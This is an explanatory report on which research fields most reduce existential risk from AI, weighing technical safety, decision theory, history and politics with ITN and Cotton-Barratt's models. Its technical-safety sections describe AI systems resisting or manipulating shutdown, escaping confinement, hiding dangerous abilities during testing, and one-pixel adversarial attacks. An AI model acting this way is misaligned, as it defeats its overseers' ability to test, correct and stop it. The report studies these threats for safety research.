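# Which research fields most reduce existential risk from advanced technology: technical AI safety, decision theory, history or politics?

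## What is being compared?

A student who wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced technology must decide what to study, and a funder with the same aim must decide whose work to pay for. In the fields compared here, machine-learning researchers try to make AI systems safe, philosophers and mathematicians work on the theory of rational choice, historians study how people handled earlier dangers, and political scientists study how governments might handle the present ones. A year or a grant spent on one field cannot go to another, so choosing between them means ranking them, at least implicitly.

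The choice between these fields took its present form in a few small research groups. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces formal work on the dangers of AI to the 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (2000) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford (2005). Such groups could not cover mathematics, forecasting and policy all at once. *How can I reduce existential risk from AI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in the early 2010s, listed research on safe designs, government regulation and an outright ban on development among its proposals, and added that most researchers in the field were unsure which would help most. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose mathematics in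 2013. People still face the same decision, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarises that AI research could become automated within a few years, which changes which careers make sense.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorted such risks into four classes: (1) humanity dies out early; (2) it survives but never reaches technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum; (3) it reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair; or (4) it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. The word "early" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts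 of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only through the heat death of the universe, and extinction then would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions.

Bostrom bases his case for singling out these risks on an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all later human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth, in expectation, at least a hundred million lives. This calculation assumes that a future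 life counts as much as a present one, which many philosophers dispute. It also can't be used to rank research fields, since it multiplies the effect of every field by the same number.

Bostrom considers extinction within a century from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes very unlikely, because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He expects most of the danger to come from future breakthroughs, and names advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (the building of machines atom by atom) and machine intelligence. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the coming century: one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in six from all causes. AI and engineered pandemics therefore make up about four-fifths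 of his total. These are personal judgements, and the total is one of the main targets of *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020). Bostrom found that earlier writers typically gave estimates of 10–20%, and says the true figure might be substantially higher or lower. Most of the writing on which field to choose concerns AI, and discusses nuclear weapons and biotechnology mainly as precedents.

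### The four fields

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. According to Burden and colleagues, work on these problems was largely theoretical before 2014 and became more experimental as deep learning (the training of large neural networks) gave people a clearer idea of what advanced AI could look like. A typical question is whether developers can confine a system more capable than themselves, so that it acts only through the channels they leave open. The engineers who build such systems and the managers who decide whether to release them would use the answer.

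Decision theory is the study of what it is rational for an agent to choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In AI research it belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. A typical question involves an AI system that gives every outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and takes whichever action it expects to score highest. Can its designers set the scores so that it neither blocks its off switch nor provokes people into pressing it? Other theorists would use the answer first, and AI designers could use it only after someone had turned the mathematics into a method.

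Historians reconstruct what people did and why. The parts of history that bear on existential risk include earlier dangerous technologies, social movements, and turning points such as the Industrial Revolution. A typical question is whether people who believed they were racing a rival to a weapon really had a rival. The answer would matter to a minister or the head of an AI company deciding whether to hurry. Haydn Belfield asks this question in *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the physicist Leo Szilárd and the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg. It is the first post listed on the *History of existential risk* topic page of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

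Political science studies how governments and other political actors gain power, make decisions and cooperate. Its work on AI overlaps with AI governance research, which deals with the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. One question in this area is how to foster trust and cooperation between the American and Chinese governments on AI development, an example given by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research organisation Convergence. Diplomats and the officials who instruct them would use the answer.

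### From a paper to a lower risk

Research lowers risk only if someone acts on it. Somebody must find something out, a person in a position to act must learn of it, that person must decide differently as a result, and the new decision must change what happens. Uptake, the chance that people who could act on a result do so, covers the middle two steps. A field can achieve nothing because it is weak at just one step, and the weak step differs from field to field.

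For technical AI safety the early steps are short, because the people who make the findings often work beside the people who build the systems. The danger is that the last step fails. With confinement, for example, a company may read the research, adopt the method and see it hold in every test, and then build a more capable system that gets out. The outcome is then the same as before, even though everyone in the chain has done their part. *How can I reduce existential risk from AI* raises this worry about the whole line of work, because a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, may always be able to find a way out of a confinement that humans designed.

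Decision theory tends to fail one step earlier, between knowing a result and acting on it. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) describes the hoped-for route, in which researchers turn a philosophical problem into a mathematical one and then into an engineering one. Work on the off switch has gone part of the way. Burden and colleagues report a result by Nate Soares and co-workers on how a system might value being switched off. If the value is too low, the system resists. If it is too high, the system manipulates its overseers into pressing the switch. If the designers balance the scores so that the system is indifferent, it has reason to gamble, forcing a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The finding is clear, but an engineer who accepts it may not know how to apply it. Developers train a neural network rather than writing in its utilities by hand, and Burden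 and colleagues think it unclear whether generally intelligent AI systems must maximise utility at all.

Historical research often fails to inform decisions because it answers questions that no decision-maker had. The 80,000 Hours review *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse* observes that most existing research does not aim at lessons for action. For example, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving wanted to know what philanthropy had achieved in the past, found little that met its needs, and commissioned its own studies. 80,000 Hours calls its review shallow, and one funder's search is weak evidence about a whole discipline, but it suggests that the gap lies in which questions historians ask, which a funder can change. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a study that starts from the decision. His paper *Can we predictably improve the far future?*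 says that people have almost no evidence of accurate forecasts beyond a century, and suggests a systematic dataset of past predictions about the far future and past attempts to influence it.

Political science research is most likely to fail at the decision stage, when officials must act on it. An official may read a sound study of how rivals come to trust each other, agree with it, and still be unable to act because of voters, superiors or the rival government. Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that there may already be enough usable knowledge but too few people willing and able to act on it. If so, money would do more good in lobbying, or in helping people with good judgement gain influence. They also warn that approaching policy makers clumsily can backfire by making governments take existential risk less seriously.

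### Marginal value and counterfactual impact

Marginal value is the difference made by one more unit of work, given the work already being done. It can be small in a field whose total value is large, for example if the first fifty researchers have already found most of what there is to find. MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, had brought its message to thousands of people, but MIRI (2013) cut its outreach because it doubted that more would have high marginal value. FHI was already doing outreach, a new centre at Cambridge was starting to, and both had more prestige than MIRI. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI applied the same reasoning to research on strategy and left most of that to others too. A ranking of fields by marginal value therefore goes out of date when other people change what they work on.

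The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, uses the light bulb as an example. If Thomas Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later, so his impact was mainly that people had it sooner. Similarly, a student has less impact by taking a research post that an equally good applicant would have filled, as does a funder by paying for a project that another funder would have supported.

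Beckstead contrasts the light bulb, which someone else would soon have invented, with the United States Constitution. Different men could easily have written a different document, and it became hard to change once in force. If scientific findings resemble the light bulb and political settlements resemble the Constitution, counterfactual impact is a reason to favor politics over laboratory work. But making a discovery three years earlier, which matters little for lighting, could matter enormously for a safety method if the dangerous system arrives within those three years.

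### Targeted and broad work

In the same dissertation, Beckstead distinguished targeted from broad attempts to shape the far future. Targeted work aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad work, such as improving education for talented young people, relies on benefits that spread in ways nobody can foresee. He treated the two as ends of a spectrum, with teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere between. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he contrasted work on particular pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to meet many possible challenges.

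A later EA Forum entry, *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, separates two things that the distinction combines: the number of steps between an action and its effect, and the number of different paths connecting them. Promoting peace can lower existential risk through countless paths, each long. Handing out malaria bed nets saves lives through one short path. An action can also have a single path with many steps.

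Technical AI safety is targeted, working through few paths and comparatively few steps. Decision theory, as used in agent foundations, aims at the same danger but needs many more steps, so it is targeted and indirect. History and political science range from targeted to broad. A study of how arms races ended, written for AI negotiators, is about as targeted as anything in computer science, while a general history of moral progress is broad. Political work on the rules for one technology is targeted. Work on political instability or distrust between great powers is broader, and 80,000 Hours classes such conditions as indirect risks, or "risk factors", in *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*. A funder who finds history too broad could therefore still fund historians who work on targeted questions.

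People have long disputed whether broad or targeted work does more good. The essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who tries to pick the specific issue that will matter most centuries later. He would almost certainly pick wrong, because he would know almost nothing of modern science or economics, but promoting peace, reflection and good institutions would have served him well. Ord replies that the comparison is misleading, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed only since about the mid-twentieth century, which give targeted work a definite focus. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. That ratio must depend heavily on how much ordinary spending on schools, science and diplomacy one counts as broad work.

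The two disagree less than it seems. Tomasik doubts that people can choose a specific focus more than a few decades ahead, so his argument is weak for a danger that may arrive sooner but still largely holds for more distant ones. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, consider the related question of whether people can improve the far future in many ways or only in a few, and reach no firm conclusion.

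### Strategy research

Some research is done to decide what to work on. Rozendal and colleagues call it strategy research and define it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between values research, which asks what to aim for, and tactics research, which asks how to execute a chosen plan. Weighing the danger from AI against the danger from pandemics to divide a budget is strategy research, and so is comparing the four fields in this report. Their question about trust between America and China is tactics research, because it assumes that easing competition over AI is worth the effort. Most technical AI safety research likewise carries out a strategy. Rozendal and colleagues also recognise "informing research", on what the world is like, and "improvement research", on the methods that other researchers use. Most history would count as informing research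 on these definitions, and decision theory could count as improvement research when it corrects the way people reason about risk.

Rozendal and colleagues want more strategy research. Their model divides research into three levels: values, strategy and tactics. The value of research at each level follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while concepts are muddled and the questions one level up remain open. It speeds up as each answer opens new questions, then slows again once researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. As a field matures, the best use of the next researcher moves from values to strategy and then to tactics. They judged existential-risk research immature enough that strategy should come first.

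The curves are a proposal with no measurements behind them, and the essay was written partly to explain why Convergence, which does strategy research, should exist. One commenter replied that this kind of research had already found almost all the major considerations it reliably could, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. The essay concedes that strategy research takes time to produce benefits, so the more likely it is that human-level AI will come soon, the better it becomes to act on the best current guess.

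## How can unlike fields be put on one scale?

The obvious way for a funder to compare work in unlike fields, such as a theorem and a treaty, is to estimate how much one more year of each kind of work would reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe. Hardly anyone can guess this figure directly, so people break it into parts they have some hope of estimating.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

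Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky developed one such breakdown at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. He rated problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, gave the three words definitions that one can multiply together, and 80,000 Hours adopted them. Applied to existential risk, they are:

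- importance = risk removed ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in work
- neglectedness = proportional increase in work ÷ one more unit of work

The share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in work each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving risk removed per unit of work. Suppose that solving a problem completely would remove one percentage point of existential risk, that 100 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve a tenth of it. Adding one person is a 1% increase, which would solve about 0.1% of the problem and so remove about a thousandth of a percentage point of risk, or 10 chances in a million.

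80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the multiplication into addition by scoring each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. The problem just described scores 14 for importance, 6 for tractability and 8 for neglectedness. In the conversion table, the total of 28 corresponds to a 0.001% reduction in existential risk per extra person, which matches the direct calculation. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of a hundred, and treats smaller gaps as close calls. It doesn't believe the real differences between problems are as large as the 10,000-fold gaps some of its scores imply, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

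In his talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called the factorisation mathematically trivial. The product equals marginal value by definition, so the framework can't be false, but it is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Tractability is usually the hardest part to estimate because it requires a forecast. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the work might solve 10–100% of an easy problem but only 1% of a slow one.

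The result also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does against global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. The same is true of research fields. "History" looks crowded and mostly irrelevant to existential risk, while "the history of how arms races ended" looks neglected and useful, although the same historian might do both. Indirect work also complicates the scoring. Biomedical researchers who never mention ageing have probably done most of the work against it, so 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort under neglectedness and lowers the tractability score to allow for the rest. A score for political science should likewise allow for the many scholars who study war and treaties without thinking about AI.

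Neglect is a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons. Few institutes study the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 EA Forum essay, complains that effective altruists prize neglectedness with very little justification. A defender can reply that returns normally diminish because people take the best opportunities first. According to the EA Forum entry, the philosopher William MacAskill and two co-authors replace neglectedness with "leverage" where returns are constant or increasing. Leverage is a factor for how existing work affects the value of additional work.

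A subtler error comes from multiplying averages. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, EA Forum, 2024) illustrates this with a box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 and is practically impossible, while the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, which suggests that an attempt is worth $250. It is actually worth less than a dollar, because the large prize comes only with the practically impossible puzzle. Alignment may be similar. If it is easy, companies may manage it without outside help, and if it is very hard, most of the risk remains but extra research may achieve little.

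### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much work it would take to align a very capable AI system. In his July 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to quantify the value of work on such problems. He assumes that researchers solve a problem once they have put in a certain amount of work, which he calls its difficulty, and that they have nothing until then. His method is for cases where one believes the difficulty is at most 30% likely to fall in any given tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years.

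He suggests that someone who knows this little should treat every doubling as equally likely to contain the threshold. The threshold is then as likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000. Statisticians call this distribution log-uniform because it is flat on a logarithmic scale.

Let *a* be the smallest plausible difficulty, *b* the largest, and *x* the total work done. On the logarithmic scale the whole range has length ln(*b*) − ln(*a*), which equals ln(*b*/*a*). Work up to *x* has covered ln(*x*/*a*) of that length. Since the distribution is flat, the chance that *x* is enough is the fraction covered:

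chance of success by *x* = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

One more unit raises the total from *x* to *x* + 1 and covers a further ln((*x* + 1)/*x*), which is very close to 1/*x* once *x* is large. Dividing by the length of the range gives the value of the extra unit:

added chance of success = 1 / (*x* ln(*b*/*a*))

The formula favours neglected fields because *x* is in the denominator. If a field has had 100 researcher-years, one more is a 1% increase and covers ten times as much of the logarithmic scale as it would in a field that has had 1,000. The bounds matter much less because they enter the formula only through a logarithm.

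The formula also distinguishes marginal value from average value, which people easily confuse. One commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that the post divided the whole field's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers, when 500 people should have much more than half the chance of 1,000. If difficulty runs from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, 500 researcher-years give about 85% of the chance that 1,000 would.

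### Two fields compared

The fields and numbers in this example are fictitious. Difficulty in both fields runs from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, so ln(*b*/*a*) is about 11.5. To convert solved problems into reduced risk, one multiplies by the risk that a solution would remove and by uptake.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years so far | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that one more year solves the problem | 0.0087% | 0.087% |
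| Risk removed if people act on the solution | 5 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Uptake | 60% | 20% |
| Risk removed by one more researcher-year | 2.6 millionths | 3.5 millionths |

Field B ranks higher than field A, even though its solution would do less and people would ignore it more often. Allowing for uptake, a solution in A would reduce risk by 3 percentage points and a solution in B by only 0.4, which favors A by a factor of 7.5. But B has had a tenth as much work, which favors B by a factor of 10. The order reverses if B's uptake falls below 15%, and nobody could measure uptake precisely enough in advance to rule that out. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the two fields are about a quarter of a point apart, far inside the range it treats as a close call.

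B's lead is also temporary. After 33 more researcher-years in B and none in A, the two fields would be level, and new people should then go to both. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority (how much the world should spend on something in total) from marginal priority (where the next person should go). Here, field A deserves far more work in total, but the next researcher should still join B.

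The ranking also changes if we account for past failures. The original formula gives the chances as they looked before anyone started. If people know that the first *x* researcher-years failed, they can rule out every difficulty below *x*, and Cotton-Barratt's corrected formula is 1 / (*x* ln(*b*/*x*)). Field A has used up two of its five factors of ten and has three left to search, while B has four left, so the correction raises A's chances more than B's. B's advantage in the chance of success per year falls from a factor of 10 to 7.5, and the two fields tie exactly, at 4.3 millionths each.

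Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who has no upper bound in mind and whose beliefs about difficulty follow a Pareto distribution. The chance from one more unit is then α/*x*, where the constant α describes how likely very high difficulties are. With the same α for both fields, B again leads by a third. The upper bound also matters in the original formula. If B's problem could take up to 100 million researcher-years instead of one million, B's figure falls to 2.5 millionths, just behind A. This hundredfold change lowers the figure by less than a third, so even large errors in the bounds have a fairly small effect on the estimate, but they can still change the order when two fields are close.

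*x* must also include future work. A problem such as alignment has a deadline, because a solution that comes after the catastrophe is worthless, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* takes *x* to be all the work that the rest of the world will have done by then. Suppose that B's total grows tenfold by the deadline and A's only doubles. Even if we know that nobody has solved either problem yet, an extra year in A is now worth five times as much as one in B. A field that is small today may therefore be a poor choice if it is about to become fashionable. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) argues that diminishing returns also affect when to do the work.

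### From one problem to a whole field

Extra research mainly brings a solution forward, as Edison's work did for the light bulb. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014), Cotton-Barratt worked out what this is worth. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and *z* is the investment so far, the next unit of investment is worth *kB*/*z*, where *k* is the chance of eventual success divided by the logarithm of the factor by which total investment might have to grow. *B* corresponds to importance, 1/*z* to neglectedness and *k* to tractability, although he had not set out to reproduce this three-factor framework. A version for fields with many funders uses annual spending in place of *z*. He tried it on nuclear fusion, using $5 billion of annual spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and an even chance of success by the time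 total spending had grown a hundredfold, and got $22 of benefit per dollar. For existential risk, *B* is the chance that the catastrophe would have happened in the year gained.

He concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, because the logarithm rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. The exceptions include building a perpetual-motion machine, which is almost certainly impossible, and travelling to other stars, which is certainly not close. In such cases, tractability can reduce the value of work to almost nothing. The formula therefore suits a field only if a solution is plausible within the amount of work that people might do. It also fits badly where part of the task is long and predictable. If a treaty needs years of routine negotiation whatever the researchers find, the first years of work cannot finish the job.

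A field such as history contains many problems, rather than one with a single threshold. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2014), Cotton-Barratt argued that the same logarithmic pattern holds for areas with many different problems, including lobbying for a range of related policy changes. In a companion essay, *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, he assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several factors of ten and that hard problems are on average no more beneficial to solve than easy ones. Each factor of ten then contains about the same number of problems and the same total benefit, but takes ten times as much work as the one before. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

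Some evidence supports him. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns predict. American drug approvals have followed a similar course, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that other causes may be at work. Roland Wagner-Döbler's results fit the law less well. He counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Research on existential risk is young. If its total progress grows with the square root of the work, a tenfold difference in past effort changes marginal value by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10. Field B then gains less from its neglect, and Field A comes out more than twice as good. This is weak evidence, because counting contributors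 is a crude way to measure progress, but it is a reason not to give neglect its full weight in a new field.

### Partial solutions and harmful results

The threshold model assigns no value to unfinished work. This suits a mathematical proof, where 99 steps out of 100 may be worth little if nobody finds the last, but not a safety method that catches half of dangerous failures or a case study that helps one negotiator avoid one mistake. In a LessWrong reply to readers of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt agreed that all-or-nothing success is not always a good model. History and policy research produce many separately useful findings, so a comparison that counts only complete solutions will tend to undervalue them.

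The formula also has no term for research that makes things worse. Suppose each researcher-year in field B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a result that people act on and that raises existential risk by one percentage point. That subtracts one millionth from B's value and puts it behind A. Rozendal and colleagues think strategy research is less likely to do direct harm than tactical advice, because its recommendations are general and leave more opportunities to correct a mistake before anyone acts. Harm can also come from making discoveries in the wrong order. In an example from Cotton-Barratt's talk, miners discover dynamite before they have the drill, and they blow up gold that they could otherwise have dug out later. If they have the drill first, they have no reason to use the dynamite.

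A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* doubts that research can be stopped if it proves harmful, because people who earn their living from a kind of work are hard to stop, especially when only they can judge it. A funder who is unsure whether a field does good should therefore consider, before starting it, how hard it would be to close.

### Why complements call for a portfolio

So far this section has valued each field separately. But when two fields are complements, each makes the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to ask which is better. For example, a safety method may go unused if no law requires it, and a law is unlikely to last if companies have no method that satisfies it.

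The log-uniform model can show how much this matters. Suppose that risk falls only if engineers find a reliable method and political researchers find a workable law that makes companies use it. Suppose also that each problem takes between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with 1,000 spent on the method so far and 100 on the law. The chance that the method has been found is 40% and the chance that the law has been found is 20%, so the chance of both is 8% if the two are independent. One more researcher-year on the law is then worth twenty times as much as one more on the method. A factor of ten comes from the law having received a tenth as much work. The remaining factor of two arises because each solution is useful only with the other, and the method is twice as likely as the law to have been found.

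If all 1,100 researcher-years had gone to the method, there would be a 41% chance of finding one but no chance of a law, so risk would not fall. An even split gives a 35% chance of solving each problem and a 12% chance of solving both. Real fields depend on each other less than this. Some companies will adopt a cheap safety method without any law, and a government can ban a dangerous project for which no method exists. Even if a method or a law would be enough on its own, diminishing returns favour spreading the work. An even split gives a 57% chance of at least one, compared with 41% for putting everything into the method.

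Cotton-Barratt makes a similar argument about the parts of a single project. He treats its value as roughly the product of the area, the intervention and the team, so an excellent team in a worthless area achieves little. When the benefits of solving a set of problems are known but their difficulties are not, he conjectures that people should divide their effort in proportion to the benefits. This split is exactly optimal if returns are logarithmic and every field has the same range of difficulty, because an extra year of work is then equally valuable in every field. On the original numbers, and treating the two fields as independent, field A should end up with 88% of the work and field B with 12%, even though the next researcher would add more value in field B.

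In what 80,000 Hours calls the portfolio approach, a group of people working together should ask what division of effort would be best overall and which way the present division should shift. Who should move depends on comparative advantage, so someone who would be good at two kinds of work should do the one that colleagues would do worst. Rozendal and colleagues add that people become specialised, so a moral philosopher may do most good by staying in moral philosophy even when more strategists are needed. For an individual, personal fit can outweigh everything in the table above. Fields A and B differ by a third, but 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

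### When research changes what others do

Strategy research lowers risk only by helping other people decide what to work on. Its worth is the value of information, or how much better people choose with the result than they would have without it.

Suppose a funder knows that uptake in field B is either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. The average is 20%, so without further study the funder picks B and expects each researcher-year to remove 3.5 millionths of risk. A study of whether officials read such research could show which figure is right. If uptake is 35%, the funder stays with B, and each researcher-year removes 6.1 millionths. If it is 5%, the funder switches to A, and each removes 2.6 millionths. The expected reduction with the study is therefore 4.3 millionths, a gain of about 0.9 for every researcher-year it guides. A one-year study makes up for the year it takes if it guides four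 years of other people's work. But it has no value if the funder would back B whatever it found.

A small field may deserve more attention than its expected results justify, because work in it can also show what is worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours notes that a problem nobody has tried could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think, and that trying it is one way to find out. Rozendal and colleagues point to the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, each of which redirected much later work. Their warning about clumsy approaches to policy makers also applies to this kind of exploration, because learning how officials respond usually requires meeting them.

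The standard models poorly capture how research affects other people's plans. In December 2014 Cotton-Barratt assumed that other funders would not react to one's own spending, but he acknowledged that they might. A promising result may attract money to a field, or other funders may see that the best opportunities have been taken and move elsewhere. He thought the assumption was approximately correct and said that he wanted data. But for research meant to change other people's plans, the assumption leaves out the main benefit.

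### Technical and strategic work on AI

Cotton-Barratt later applied this kind of reasoning to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, lists a recommended grant of $119,670 to him on its page *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. The grant was to study which projects would most reduce harm from superintelligent AI. The project abstract describes a model of the cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety. The model includes diminishing returns and uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive, what design it will have, and whether something better will rapidly supersede it. According to the abstract, direct safety work is preferable if such AI comes soon, while theory and building up the field matter more if it is distant.

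The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt, distinguishes technical from strategic work. Technical work makes AI systems more predictable, transparent and aligned. Strategic work studies the political setting of AI development, ways to discourage arms races, and how to set priorities. Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress, partly to compare the two kinds of work. The interview gives no figures from the model, but it reports that technical projects fit such models best because they have clearer feedback. For example, an improvement to a training method produces a system that researchers can examine. Spending on strategic ethics research might be vital, but its effect is hard to quantify.

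This difficulty can bias a ranking. If a funder counts only measured effects, strategic work will look weak whether or not it is. Seb Farquhar, another colleague, made a simpler argument. He saw that funding for strategy, outreach and policy had not kept up with the growth of AI safety research, and suggested that more people work in those areas. His argument considers only how neglected the areas are, so it has to assume that the extra strategists would find something useful to do.

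Cotton-Barratt gave another reason, which he called near-sightedness, to be careful about distant scenarios. People judge near problems better than remote ones, and work on a remote problem may rest on the wrong concepts altogether. In the interview's example, researchers spend years making neural networks safe, and then advanced AI turns out to use a different design.

Cotton-Barratt's models have produced firmer estimates in medicine, where people can measure the output. In his illustration, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in total research adds about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. He lists studies that apply the method to neglected diseases and to medical research as a whole. Existential risk has no comparable record of results for calibrating the models. In the 2025 discussion *Is There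 An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Michael Dickens knew of only one attempt to model cost-effectiveness in AI safety, by Nuño Sempere in 2021. Dickens expected that changing the inputs to any such model would radically change the results, but he still thought people should build more of them.

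## How much risk can technical AI safety research remove?

Technical AI safety research can remove, at most, the part of existential risk that comes from AI systems doing things their developers and users did not intend. People who rank this field first think that part is large. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued briefly, in a reply to Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), that AI systems may come to pursue things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. He added that this is less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do.

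The argument applies to institutions as well as companies. Suppose governments agree on an excellent treaty that lets only a few licensed laboratories run the most powerful systems. If the laboratories can't make those systems do what they intend, the licence doesn't help them. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI systems safely into society.

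Critch and Krueger also explain why a mistake could be fatal even if an AI system has no hostile aim. They call a system prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and nobody could stop or reverse the change. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and digestible food, whereas machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill people, so a prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would probably kill people as a side effect. They don't estimate how much of this danger safety work could remove, and say that such an estimate would require a rigorous theory of human safety that does not yet exist.

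People can't use such systems safely without alignment, but they could also choose not to build them. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone should build prepotent AI when AI that people can still stop might bring great benefits. An effective ban would remove the risk without any technical solution, so the case for putting technical work first depends on the likelihood that somebody will build these systems anyway.

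### What the research would have to deliver

Critch and Krueger list five ways in which people might release an AI system that humanity could not survive:

1. No single team is responsible, for example because one group's system acquires a missing ability from another group's published algorithm.
2. The developers don't realise that the system is, or will become, unstoppable.
3. They know how powerful it is but wrongly believe it is aligned.
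4. It gets out against their wishes, through an accident, a theft or its own actions.
5. They release it on purpose, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

Technical safety research can help most when developers don't recognise that an AI system is powerful or misaligned, or when a system might escape. It can help much less when developers don't care about safety, or when no single team created the danger.

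Training methods determine what a system tries to do. In preference learning, for example, developers use people's judgements to teach a system which behaviour they want. To prevent a catastrophe, the training would have to work even in situations it never included. Christiano describes the problem as ensuring that a system always has some property when developers can test for it only during training.

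Tests for dangerous behaviour would have to find dangerous failures before release, and a good average score is not enough. Critch and Krueger cite a 2017 experiment by Su and co-workers, in which a neural network classified 86% of a standard set of small images correctly. The experimenters could make it misclassify 68% of the images by changing a single pixel in each. A more capable system could also behave well because it is being tested, and Critch and Krueger warn that developers may unintentionally select systems that hide abilities people consider dangerous.

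The required reliability is also very high. Critch imagines a million operations, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system or one AI system upgrading another. If the operations are independent, one must be about 99.99994% sure that each will go safely to be even 55% sure that all of them will. But copies of one model share flaws and will tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard for each operation could be lower, though a failure would then happen in many places at once.

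Interpretability research looks inside a system to find out how it reaches its decisions. It would have to reveal a dangerous aim in a system whose behaviour still looks good. Monitoring a system in use would have to catch a harmful action early enough for someone to stop it. Critch and Krueger point out that even then, a government may find it politically impossible to switch off a system that runs something as vital as food distribution.

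No single method has to be perfect if developers use several. Three checks that each miss one dangerous system in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, provided that their errors are independent. But a system that was good at hiding its aims might pass all three.

### Reading a model's internal state

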